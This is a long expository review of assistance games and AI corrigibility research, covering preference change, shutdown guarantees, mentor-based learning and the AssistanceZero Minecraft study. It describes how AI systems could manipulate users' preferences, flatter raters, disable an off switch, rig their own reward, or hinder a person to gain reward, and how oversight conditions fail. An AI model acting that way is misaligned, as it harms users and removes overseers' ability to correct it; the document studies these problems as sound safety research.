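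Milli and Dragan prove that in every game with a shared payoff, the average payoffs follow this order, allowing for ties. The pragmatic robot is the best partner for an informative person, so the first row is at least as good as the second. By definition, informative people do at least as well with a literal robot as literal people do, so the second row is at least as good as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so the third row is at least as good as the last. A designer who doesn't know how people will behave therefore risks less with a literal robot. In the block example, the pragmatic robot has the higher average only if more than half of people act to inform.

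Experimental data made the pragmatic robot look even worse. Milli and Dragan used an earlier experiment in which 60 people steered across a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. The experimenters told some of them that another person would learn from their route. The robots had to infer from the routes which colours were safe. Even with the people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one, although the difference was not statistically significant.

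One reason is that the model of an informative person was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were trying to teach. But in simulations with that mixture of people, the pragmatic robot was still more accurate, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways the simulations didn't capture.

A model that predicts behaviour better won't necessarily fix this. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible objectives, in which one model makes the observed actions four times as probable as another does but is worse at identifying the objectives behind them. To tell the objectives apart, a robot needs to know how much more often people take an action under one objective than under the other. A model can get that ratio wrong while predicting most actions well. (The paper prints a cube where its own numbers give a square, which would reverse the comparison, but the claim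 is correct.)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, whether or not its model of them is accurate. The block example supports this. With a pragmatic robot, anyone who learns that "side" means wide and "top" means tall can get the shape she wants. With a literal robot and a prior below 1/3, someone who wants the wide shape can't get it, however well she understands the robot.

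## Preferences that change

A person who conveys her preferences perfectly may later want something else. The standard theorems leave this out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep θ fixed throughout the game. The off-switch theorem assumes that an action is worth the same to Alice when she approves it as when she lives with the result. Good's theorem on free information assumes that getting the information doesn't change the utilities of the outcomes. Neth notes that Rob's proposal could change Alice's preferences, and that Rob might even have a reason to change them, but Neth sets the problem aside.

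*Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that preferences change. Teenagers care more than adults about novelty and the approval of their peers, while older people care more about close relationships. Hunger changes how patient people are. After a difficult choice, people tend to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their preferences were weak to begin with. The wording of a question also matters. People like a medical treatment better when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its death rate, so even a machine that asks before acting has some influence on the answer.

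When a person's preferences change, old evidence can mislead the machine about what the person wants now. "Better off" also no longer has a single meaning, because the person may judge the same outcome differently before and after the change.

### Changes that would happen anyway

Suppose the owner of a drinks machine wants coffee for 100 days and tea from then on, and orders the wrong drink 10% of the time. The machine makes whatever she has ordered most often. By day 100 it has counted about 90 orders for coffee and 10 for tea. Tea then catches up by about 0.8 orders a day, so she gets the wrong drink for roughly the next 100 days.

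The machine can recover faster by giving old orders less weight. If each order counts for 90% as much as the next day's, the tea orders outweigh the coffee orders in about a week. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) applies this idea to people's dated comparisons between a language model's answers, and its guarantee depends on a limit to how far preferences drift. However, the machine also discards good evidence about people whose preferences haven't changed. If an owner always wants coffee but orders tea by mistake 30% of the time, this machine will keep making her tea on a few per cent of mornings, whereas one that counted all orders equally would eventually stop.

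Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, work out how much change in preferences a learner can tolerate. Their machine repeatedly picks two of K options and sees which one wins the comparison. Over T rounds in which preferences switch S times, its total shortfall from always picking the current favourite grows roughly like √(SKT), and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. The average shortfall per round therefore grows roughly like √(SK/T). If the number of switches is fixed, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows. But if preferences switch once every 100 rounds, S grows in proportion to T and the average doesn't shrink.

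When a person's preferences change, the machine's choices have to be compared with the option the person prefers at the time. *ANACONDA* (2022) gives the example of a person who prefers one option for the first half of the rounds and another for the second. A machine that always offers the first option does about as well as any machine that never changes its offer, but it offers the wrong option half the time.

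Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the human's preferences change any number of times, as long as the whole sequence of preference types is settled before play begins. They can allow this because the human in their model signals the current θ each time. The machine has to learn what the signals mean, and that can stay the same while the preferences change. For example, if a machine has learned that one knock means tea and two mean coffee, it can bring its owner the right drink even if she changes her mind every morning.

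### Changes that respond to the machine

If the sequence is fixed in advance, preferences can't respond to what the machine has done. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove in an appendix that their learners need this condition.

Suppose the owner wants tea, coffee or cocoa, and can only knock once or twice. Owner and machine both score 1 if she gets the drink she wants and 0 otherwise. Each morning an adversary chooses which drink that is. The adversary knows how both players learn and everything that has happened so far, but not how their random choices will turn out that day.

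In hindsight, a fixed code that ignored the least frequent drink and gave each of the other two its own signal would have been right on at least two-thirds of mornings. The learners can't match this, because there is always some drink that they will get right with a probability of at most 1/2. Suppose they would get tea right more than half the time, and coffee too. Since they randomise separately, there must be one signal that the machine answers with tea more than half the time, and another that it answers with coffee more than half the time. There are only two signals, so the machine makes cocoa less than half the time whichever one it receives, and the adversary chooses cocoa. The learners therefore fall behind the fixed code by at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 of a point a round, however long they play.

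With N preferences and N − 1 signals, the gap is at least (N − 2)/(2N) a round. The paper's positive result guarantees only about 63% of the best total, and with three drinks a score of 1/2 would still meet that guarantee. With five preferences and four signals, the best code scores at least 0.8 a round, and 63.2% of that is about 0.506, so a score of 1/2 falls short of even this weaker guarantee.

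The proof shows that no guarantee of this kind can cover every way preferences might respond. It doesn't show that ordinary influence makes assistance useless, because nobody's tastes change in whatever way would make a drinks machine fail. A more realistic worry is that a machine that shares its owner's payoff could raise that payoff by changing what she wants.

### Whose preferences count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this worry with a Markov decision process in which the person's preference type can change. When the machine takes action a in state s and the person has type θ, the world moves to state s′ and the person to type θ′ with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a). Each type has a reward function that covers every possible event, including events that would happen while the person had a different type. This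 matters because people have views about what should happen to them after they change. The machine knows all the reward functions and how its actions affect the person, so none of the problems below come from ignorance.

In the paper's main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob values the machine doing nothing at 10 a step and being shown the theories at −100. As a believer, he values the machine doing nothing at −100 and being shown the theories at 100.

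Over H steps, a machine could judge its behaviour by Bob's initial, current or final preferences:

- Initial: the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀)
- Current: the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)
- Final: the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H)

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and there are three steps.

| Standard | Never expose Bob | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Current preferences | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
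| Final preferences | 30 | 300 |

Initial preferences favour leaving Bob alone, while current and final preferences favour turning him into a conspiracy theorist. By the current standard, exposure scores 110 less than doing nothing on the first step and 90 more on each later one, so its total is higher from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues prove that this generalises to simple models with two preference types and irreversible influence. If the machine can score more per step with the changed person than with the unchanged one, the current standard favours influence whenever the period is long enough.

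Making the machine look only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets more attention now but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted machine keeps serving it.

The current standard also adds the rewards of different selves, which requires a common unit. If Bob the believer's utilities were all a quarter as large, he would make the same choices, but the total for exposing him would be −100 + 25 + 25 = −50, so the machine would not expose him.

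Carroll and colleagues say that existing systems already resemble some of these standards. A recommender trained on clicks roughly maximises current preferences. Training a language model on people's ratings is closer to the final standard, because people rate an answer after reading it, and this creates an incentive to flatter them.

The paper compares eight standards. The table shows how each would affect Bob and Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

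| Standard | Exposes Bob? | Pushes Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Yes | No |
| Final preferences | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial preferences | No | Yes |
| The preferences the person would have had without the machine | No | Yes |
| Current preferences, with no influence on them allowed | No | No |
| Current preferences, looking one step ahead | No | Yes |
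| One type that the designer has declared correct | Depends on the type | Depends on the type |
| No harm to any self | No | No |

The last standard requires the machine to make every type better off compared with a machine that does nothing, where the types are one person's possible selves rather than different people. Any exposure makes natural Bob worse off, so the machine may do nothing at all.

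That seems right for Bob, but the paper also describes Diana, who is tired and lying on the sofa. An AI trainer could nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but would be glad of once she had more energy. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so every standard that protects Bob from conspiracy theories also stops the trainer from nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the numbers alone may not determine the right behaviour. Someone has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

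### Russell's reply

Russell considered manipulation in his 2017 essay. He wrote that if the machine must maximise the human's original reward function, giving the human a new one that is easier to maximise "does not do the robot any good". This is the initial standard, which protects natural Bob.

Carroll and colleagues, Russell among them, later showed that judging outcomes by people's original preferences doesn't remove every reason to influence them. The machine pushes Derek into poetry because he originally wanted it, and keeps him there although he is now miserable. A machine can also gain by preventing a change. In the paper's cooking game, a player enjoys only serving plates, but comes to like any task he tries. The machine keeps him away from the onions because, if he put one in a pot, he would start serving fewer plates, which is a loss by his original preferences.

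How well the reply works depends on why the person changed. It works well if she has only learned a fact. Suppose she gave up coffee to protect her heart and then discovers that coffee is harmless. She still wants good health and a pleasant drink, so her original reward function still applies, and the machine only needs to update its beliefs about coffee.

Russell's stipulation that the machine must maximise a person's original preferences works badly for someone who matures. Suppose a woman of 25 buys the attic machine and wants the old papers gone, which is worth +10 to her. At 45, after her mother's death, she treasures them, and losing them would be worth −50. A machine that knows her original preferences and must maximise them assigns 10 to throwing the papers away and 0 to asking her, because she would say no. Its incentive to defer, Δ, is therefore −10, which gives it a reason to bypass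 her. The stipulation removes the machine's reason to manipulate her, but it also removes its reason to listen to her once she has changed by herself.

Hardship can count for the reply or against it. If a machine costs someone her career and she gradually stops wanting one, a machine that goes by her original preferences won't count that change as a success. But if she lost the career before the machine arrived, her "original" preferences may be the ones she had already adapted to the loss. The same problem arises if Bob is already a believer at the start, because the machine will then keep him one and bring him back if he drifts away. Some adaptation is also an achievement. A person who loses the use of her legs may build a life she values highly, and a machine that went by her earlier preferences would keep treating that life as second best.

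*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise argues that whether a machine should follow a change in someone's moral judgements depends on what caused it. If people were still forming their views, their later answers deserve more weight. If they had stopped considering all the information, designers could reasonably disregard the change, although both causes could produce the same sequence of answers.

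### Choosing for a changing self

Philosophers have studied this problem in people's own lives. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that some choices, such as whether to have a child, don't fit the usual expected-utility calculation. People can't know in advance what being a parent will be like for them, and the experience may change what they care about. A machine could consult statistics about how satisfied other parents are, but Paul doubts that someone can learn from such averages how her own life would feel to her. She suggests that people can instead choose such an experience to discover who they will become. In an assistance game, the human is supposed to know θ, but a person facing such a choice knows at most her current θ.

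Asking whether the later self approves isn't enough to decide between two choices, because the later self might approve of either one. A woman deciding whether to have a child, for example, might later be equally glad of whichever choice she made.

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a person should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, treating those selves somewhat like members of a group. In the attic example, the machine would leave the papers alone if the woman's present self had more than 1/6 of the weight and her 25-year-old self had the rest. This is a reasonable compromise, but like adding up different people's utilities, it needs weights and a common unit, and people can reasonably disagree about the weights.

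It also needs a rule about which selves to include. Suppose natural Bob and Bob the believer both have a say over all three steps, whichever of them exists. The machine then exposes Bob if the believer has more than about 35% of the weight. That seems to give too much influence to a self who need never exist. But if only selves that exist have a say, the machine can create a believer to gain his approval.

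### What has to stay the same

A benefit theorem can hold even when preferences change. Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers choose a measure that assigns a number to every complete history, including the person's preferences along the way, the problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The usual proof of benefit on average then works for that measure, whatever causes the person to change, including the machine's own actions.

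However, the result guarantees little if the machine can affect which reward function it is judged by. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A banker's reward function gives 10 and a doctor's gives 1, but asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under either. The child asks the mother and scores 9 instead of 1, even though asking the father would have scored 1 higher under both reward functions.

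Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the machine can't shift the average of the reward functions it will end up with. Even this condition is too weak, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether a machine plays white or black at chess, and the machine is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. The machine is still equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the average hasn't changed, but it now loses on purpose.

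Both cases are excluded if the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts the machine can't affect. In the paper's example, an instruction to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago meets this condition, and corresponds to Russell's reply. An instruction to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour doesn't, because the machine could write the note itself. But the machine could safely maximise what someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the machine on. This version lets people mature, but the machine has to estimate how their lives would have gone without it. It also gives the machine no credit for good influence, such as teaching someone to love music.

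The stability assumption can therefore be much weaker than a fixed preference type. Let ω stand for the facts that determine the yardstick, and W(h, ω) for the value of a complete history h. Suppose that the machine can't affect ω, has the correct prior over it and the correct model of the person, and could copy the baseline policy π₀. Then:

max E[W(h, ω) | π] ≥ E[W(h, ω) | π₀]

The standard assistance game is the special case in which ω is θ and W is the sum of the rewards under θ. In the general case, preferences can change by any amount, and only the standard for judging outcomes has to stay the same whatever the machine does.

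Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the machine is running. Designers would therefore have to decide in advance how to weigh a person's earlier and later selves, and specify that weighting correctly. Russell's proposal was meant to spare them this kind of task.

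## Guarantees that do not depend on uncertainty about values

Designers could avoid part of that task by proving only that a machine leaves people no worse off than a safe baseline, such as a machine that has shut down or a trusted person doing the same job. This is weaker than proving that the machine serves people's values as well as possible, but the proof may not need the machine to be uncertain about human values, or to have any beliefs about them.

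### Shutdown orders

Carey and Everitt prove such a guarantee for a machine that a human can order to shut down. It requires the three conditions that Nayebi borrowed for the off-switch game: the machine obeys shutdown orders (obedience), the human stops the machine whenever that looks better for her (vigilance), and a shutdown doesn't leave her below 0 (caution). All three concern what the machine and the human do, not what the machine believes. An order must also shut down any other agents the machine has created.

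If what the human observes makes stopping the better choice, she orders it, the machine obeys, and she gets the utility of a shutdown. Otherwise, carrying on is at least as good as a shutdown. Either way, she does at least as well as if the machine had shut down, and caution means that the average utility of a shutdown is at least 0. The proof does not depend on the machine's goal, so a fixed-objective machine that obeyed shutdown orders would qualify too.

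The guarantee holds however often a vigilant human stops the machine needlessly. The overcautious Alice refused every hotel she would dislike and 2% of those she would like. With an obedient machine, she never gets a hotel she dislikes, and she does only 0.31 worse on average than with a machine that books without asking. If the human knows her own preferences, the proof works for each preference type separately, so every type does at least as well as under shutdown, whereas the assistance-game theorems guarantee a benefit only on average.

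A human can end up worse off if she fails to shut the machine down when she needs to. Suppose 99% of a machine's proposals are worth 10 and 1% are worth −5,000. If she stops every bad proposal, she averages 9.9. If she misses one bad proposal in five, she averages 9.9 − 10 = −0.1 and would be better off without the machine. Carey and Everitt prove that if she has any chance of missing a needed shutdown, some utility functions make her expected utility arbitrarily low.

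People are bad at this kind of watching. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a law article about halting AI systems, points out that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely requires them to act. It cites Green, who studied 41 oversight policies and concluded that the policies rely on a check that people cannot perform. The better the machine usually behaves, the less likely the condition is to hold.

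The strongest objection is that designers can't check vigilance or caution without knowing what the human values. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises an ordinary reward subject to all three conditions, but they concede that a designer who had the human's true utility function could maximise that instead. They suggest partial substitutes, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits, tools that detect lying, and penalties for large or irreversible effects.

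Their conditions also allow some manipulation. In one of their examples, a machine cures cancer and manipulates people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue, because the overall result is still good for her.

### When an assistance-game player stops in time

A machine could also stop without being told. Carey and Everitt call a machine shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever the human, given what she has observed, would be better off with it stopped. Together with caution, this guarantees the same benefit and doesn't require anyone to watch the machine constantly. They list four conditions under which the machine in an assistance game is shutdown aligned:

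1. It can tell the human's preference type from its observations.
2. Its own decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The human never orders a shutdown when carrying on would be better.
4. It knows everything the human has observed, apart from her preference type.

A machine that meets these conditions knows everything the human knows and can stop at any time, so it continues only when continuing is at least as good for her as stopping. This argument doesn't depend on the ban on needless orders, which Carey and Everitt use in their proof to show that the machine would follow any shutdown order a vigilant human would give.

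These conditions are demanding for a proposal based on value uncertainty, since the machine must have no such uncertainty left when it decides. The human also must not give needless orders, although a vigilant human could. Uncertainty matters in a different theorem of theirs. If a cautious, shutdown-aligned machine controls its own shutdown, doesn't always shut down, and can't rule out that stopping is better, it must keep the human vigilant and obey her orders.

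Carey and Everitt also show that a machine with the wrong model of the human can do worse than if it had shut down. In their example, the human wants one of three options and reports which. The machine can average more than 2/3 by distorting her report and then correcting for the distortion. If it is wrong about how the distortion works, it averages −2/3, while shutting down gives 0. A machine that leaves her report alone and follows it averages 2/3 whether or not it is right about the distortion.

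### Ranking deference above usefulness

Nayebi builds obedience into the machine's goal. The machine maximises a weighted sum of five scores, with weights far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. The weights below satisfy Nayebi's conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10.

| What the machine scores | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 43 |
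| Switch access | 0 if the off switch still works as before, down to −1 | 23 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise | 22 |
| Low impact | 0 for no lasting side effects, down to −1 | 21 |
| Task reward | −10 to 10 | 1 |

If the machine acts without asking and everything else goes perfectly, its total is −43 + 22 + 10 = −11. If it waits and everything else goes as badly as possible, its total is 43 − 22 − 21 − 10 = −10. Waiting still scores higher, so the machine always waits, whatever it believes about the human's values, however sure it is, and however often she makes mistakes. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's method as achieving corrigibility without uncertainty about preferences. Carey's machine with the mistyped sign would also wait, as long as the mistake affected only its task reward.

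This makes the machine less useful. It would wait for the toddler in the self-driving car, which lowers the average value of the trip from 7.9 to 6.3. It also can't withdraw a proposal that it knows to be bad, because switching itself off scores −1 for deference. It can only send a truthful warning and wait.

Ranking low impact above the task can also reward a machine for getting itself stopped. Suppose the designers' measure counts clearing an attic as a large impact and being stopped as a small one. The machine then does best by telling the owner whichever true statement is most likely to make her refuse to let it proceed.

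### Correctable and beneficial

The ranking secures only obedience, and Nayebi's proof that corrigibility and benefit are independent rests on two small examples.

In one example, going ahead is worth −2 to the human and stopping is worth −1. The machine waits for her decision, tells the truth and would stop if she said so, but she approves everything. She ends up at −2 even though the machine is fully corrigible. Vigilance alone would not be enough, because stopping the machine every time would still leave her at −1, so caution is needed too.

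In the other case, going ahead is worth a small amount, say 0.5, and stopping is worth 0. The machine disables its off switch and acts at once, so the human gains 0.5 but cannot correct the machine.

An off switch is most valuable when a proof of benefit rests on a mistake, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake and can stop the machine without doing further damage.

Nayebi extends the guarantees to many rounds, and to machines that plan imperfectly or learn their five scores with some error. The extension limits the chance that the machine acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but it guarantees little about the human's benefit. Let B be the most that the task can be worth in one round, and let g be the lowest expected task reward in any round where the machine breaks no safety rule. The theorem's lower limit on the human's benefit is negative unless g equals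 B, so the theorem can rule out a loss for her only if every round earns the maximum and the machine makes no errors.

The theorem also works only for machines that heavily discount future rewards. Nayebi notes that if a machine values the next round's rewards at least half as much as this round's, raising the weight on deference can't satisfy the conditions, and designers would have to clip the rewards. The definitions imply an even lower limit, under one tenth, because the margin that protects low impact can't exceed the weight on low impact but must outweigh future rewards that grow with the sum of all the weights.

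### Learning from a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a trusted mentor as the baseline. The machine can hand any decision to the mentor, who might be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The machine assigns probabilities to many models of the world and keeps only enough of the most likely ones for their combined probability to exceed a level β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

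Suppose β is 95% and three models have probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. The machine keeps the first two. A bold plan is worth 0.9 under the most likely model and 0.1 under the second, while a dull plan is worth 0.5 under both. The machine chooses the dull plan. If β were 85%, it would keep only the most likely model and choose the bold plan.

Such a machine would rarely try anything new on its own, so it sometimes asks the mentor. To decide when to ask, it picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random, according to its probabilities, and calculates how well the mentor would do. The more this exceeds its worst-case estimate of how well it would do itself, the more likely it is to ask. Cohen and Hutter prove that the machine's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

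They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic machine probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even one its designers didn't think of. For each such event, the machine considers a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever after. Before the event, no observation can distinguish this model from the real world. While the machine keeps that model, causing the event has a worst-case value of 0, so it does something else or asks the mentor. The proof only covers events that the machine's models have enough computing power to recognise.

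The probability that the machine causes the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior probability of the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a risk below 1% requires a β above 99.999999%. Cohen and Hutter suggest raising w in practice by letting the mentor make all the decisions at first.

A pessimistic machine can sometimes do better than its mentor. In the paper's example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin, so the mentor averages 3/4. The machine learns to choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. But the theorem about new events applies to good ones too, so a very pessimistic machine would probably leave it to the mentor to bring about any unprecedented benefit.

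The proofs assume that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the machine considers. For rich sets of models, nobody could carry out the calculations. The machine also sees its reward at every step, unlike the machine in the original assistance game. The guarantee is that it will match the mentor on that reward, which benefits people only if the reward measures what they value.

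### The same starting point

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) object to the baseline used in earlier guarantees of this kind. In their example, one action leads to Heaven, where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. A machine that enters Hell counts as a success under the earlier baseline, because it then does as well as a mentor would in Hell. Cohen and Hutter's result uses this baseline, since it compares the machine with the mentor from whatever situation the machine has reached. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about new events partly addresses the problem, because entering Hell would be unprecedented.

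Plaut and colleagues, including Russell, instead start the machine and the mentor in the same place and compare their total rewards. The machine asks for help when its situation is unlike those in which it has asked before, and otherwise mostly relies on what it has learned. They prove that the machine's average shortfall per step relative to the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as the task gets longer.

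The machine never sees a reward, so its behaviour can't depend on which reward function people use to judge it. The guarantee holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. In assistance-game terms, the guarantee covers every preference type, and the machine needs no prior over types.

The machine does need to know a suitably limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. It also has to observe the whole situation and judge perfectly how similar two situations are. What the mentor would do in one situation must work nearly as well in a similar one. Some such assumptions are unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that without restrictions on the mentor's policy, a machine may either have to keep asking for help indefinitely or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would always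 avoid one.

Progress can be very slow. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limits on both the shortfall and the number of questions grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, the limit on questions over a million steps is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10. Real situations usually take far more than ten numbers to describe.

| Guarantee | Baseline | Who benefits | What it assumes about the human |
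|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance games | Any policy the machine could copy | People on average, under the prior | The machine has the right model of her behaviour |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution | A neutral level of 0 | People on average, or every type if each knows its preferences and can safely stop the machine | She never misses a shutdown that she needs |
| Five ranked scores, one round | The same | The same | The same, but nothing for deference alone |
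| Pessimism with a mentor | The mentor, from wherever the machine has got to | People whose values match the reward | The machine considers the mentor's true policy |
| Help in unfamiliar situations | The mentor, from the same start | Every type, in the long run | The mentor's policy belongs to a known set and carries over to similar situations |

A guarantee based on a mentor can hold even when the mentor chooses badly. Suppose the owner who doesn't know her mother's memoir is in the attic acts as her machine's mentor. She would throw the papers away, and so does the machine. She loses 50 either way, so the machine has done no worse than its baseline.

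## From a theorem about an ideal player to a machine that is built

A machine that matches its mentor, like one that plays an assistance game perfectly, begins as a mathematical definition. The proofs show that any player fitting the definition benefits people if the premises hold. A company that wants to sell a household machine with such a guarantee still has to take four steps:

1. Compute the policy that the theorem describes.
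2. Settle for an approximation if the computation would take too long.
3. Build or train a system that follows the policy.
4. Verify that the system and its surroundings satisfy the premises.

### Planning over beliefs

Asking an owner about her attic is useful only because her answer changes the machine's estimate of what she wants. Suppose again that 90% of owners want their old papers gone and that owners answer wrongly 10% of the time. The machine gets a yes 82% of the time. A yes raises the probability that the owner wants the papers gone to 98.8%, which makes throwing them away worth about 9.27. A no lowers the probability to 50%, so the machine leaves the papers alone, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.82 × 9.27 = 7.6.

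In a longer task, the machine has to make this kind of calculation for everything it might do now and later. Write s for the state of the world and b for the machine's probabilities over preference types. The value of the best policy satisfies:

V(s, b) = max over actions a of [R(s, a; b) + γ × E[V(s′, b′)]]

R(s, a; b) is the average reward of action a under b, and s′ and b′ are the state and the probabilities after the human responds. To score its first action, the machine must know V for every belief it might end up with. If the human can do ten things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after 20 steps, and each could leave the machine with different beliefs.

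Neth notes that even approximate Bayesian updates are NP-hard to compute in general. But such results describe the worst case, and some games are easy. For example, the machine that makes morning drinks only has to count orders.

### A guaranteed share of the best result

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a simpler game, in which only the players' knowledge carries over from one round to the next. The human's policy assigns an action to each preference, and the machine's policy assigns a response to each human action. Even in this game, 20 preferences, 5 human actions and 10 machine responses give 5²⁰ × 10⁵ pairs of policies, or about 10¹⁹.

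They measure success by assistance regret:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (total reward the players earned)

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the best result that the players aim for. Suppose the best pair would have earned 800 over 1,000 rounds and the players earned 450. With α = 1, the target is 800 and their regret is 350. With α = 1 − 1/e (about 0.632), the target falls to about 506 and the regret to about 56.

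The share 1 − 1/e comes from a problem about choosing a limited number of responses. Suppose the human's action only sends a signal, she has two signals, and the machine can bring one of three picnic hampers. The first hamper suits preference types 1, 2 and 3, the second suits 4, 5 and 6, and the third suits 2, 3, 5 and 6. The players must choose one hamper for each signal. A greedy method picks the third hamper first, because it suits the most types, then adds one of the others, and together the two suit five of the six types. The first and second hampers together would suit all six.

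The greedy method always gets at least 63% of the best result. With k signals, adding the best k hampers would close the whole gap between the current result and the best result, so at least one of them closes at least 1/k of it, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the gap remains. That is 25% for two signals, 35% for ten, and never more than 1/e, or about 37%.

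Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method because the human's action in their game can affect the reward as well as send a signal. The method still relies on the same diminishing returns, since an extra response adds less when the machine already has good ones. The hardness result also comes from the problem of choosing hampers, which computer scientists call maximum coverage. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing a larger share than 1 − 1/e is NP-hard. A fast learner that beat this bound in assistance games would also beat it in maximum coverage, so none can exist unless RP = NP.

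Over T rounds, the learners' regret grows roughly like T^(3/4) at most. Their average shortfall per round therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/4), so cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code before they start, the regret grows only like √T, and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

The limit on regret also grows with the number of actions. With 5 human actions, 10 responses and no shared code, it stays above one point a round, the most anyone can earn, for about the first three million rounds, or about six years at one round a minute. This is true even ignoring a logarithm and an unstated constant. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a better analysis might reduce this dependence.

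The algorithm requires more from the human than from the machine. In every round, she has to use all her past preferences to compute a good pair of policies, one for each player, and then play her own. She also has to change the pair rarely enough for the machine to adapt. The machine runs a standard learning method, with a separate copy for each action she might take. If they share a code, she can communicate a new policy to the machine through a sequence of actions.

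Nobody uses a household machine this way, and the theorem does not cover people who behave differently. Even someone who follows the algorithm might earn less than she would alone. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open how to extend their results to long tasks under a single fixed preference, the kind of game Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors defined in 2016.

### An approximate player in Minecraft

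Russell and seven colleagues at Berkeley gave up such guarantees in *AssistanceZero* and looked for a policy that works well in practice. Their test is based on Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. An assistant helps a person build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, but only the person can see the plan. Both gain 1 point when either correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 when either does so incorrectly. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

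The assistant's neural network estimates which block belongs in each space and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses these estimates to simulate the results of different actions. This only approximates planning over beliefs, because the network learns from practice games to guess the plan, without doing Bayesian updating, and it guesses each space separately. If the walls might be all brick or all stone, it gives every block a 50% chance of each and does not represent the fact that the blocks must match.

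The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what works. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The table shows how well each assistant worked with a simulated person on houses it had not seen in training.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Built by the assistant |
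|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the best adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Network with search | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

One adjustment to PPO was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. The paper warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then earn more reward by keeping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

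The researchers also trained assistants in ways that resemble the training of language models. One learned to predict what a person would build next, and another then learned to imitate an expert helper. A more lifelike simulated person needed 245 actions to build alone. Each of these assistants saved that person about 5 actions, while the assistance-game assistant saved about 65. The paper doesn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method companies use to train chatbots on people's ratings.

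Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human, in random order. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. Several liked how it learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them.

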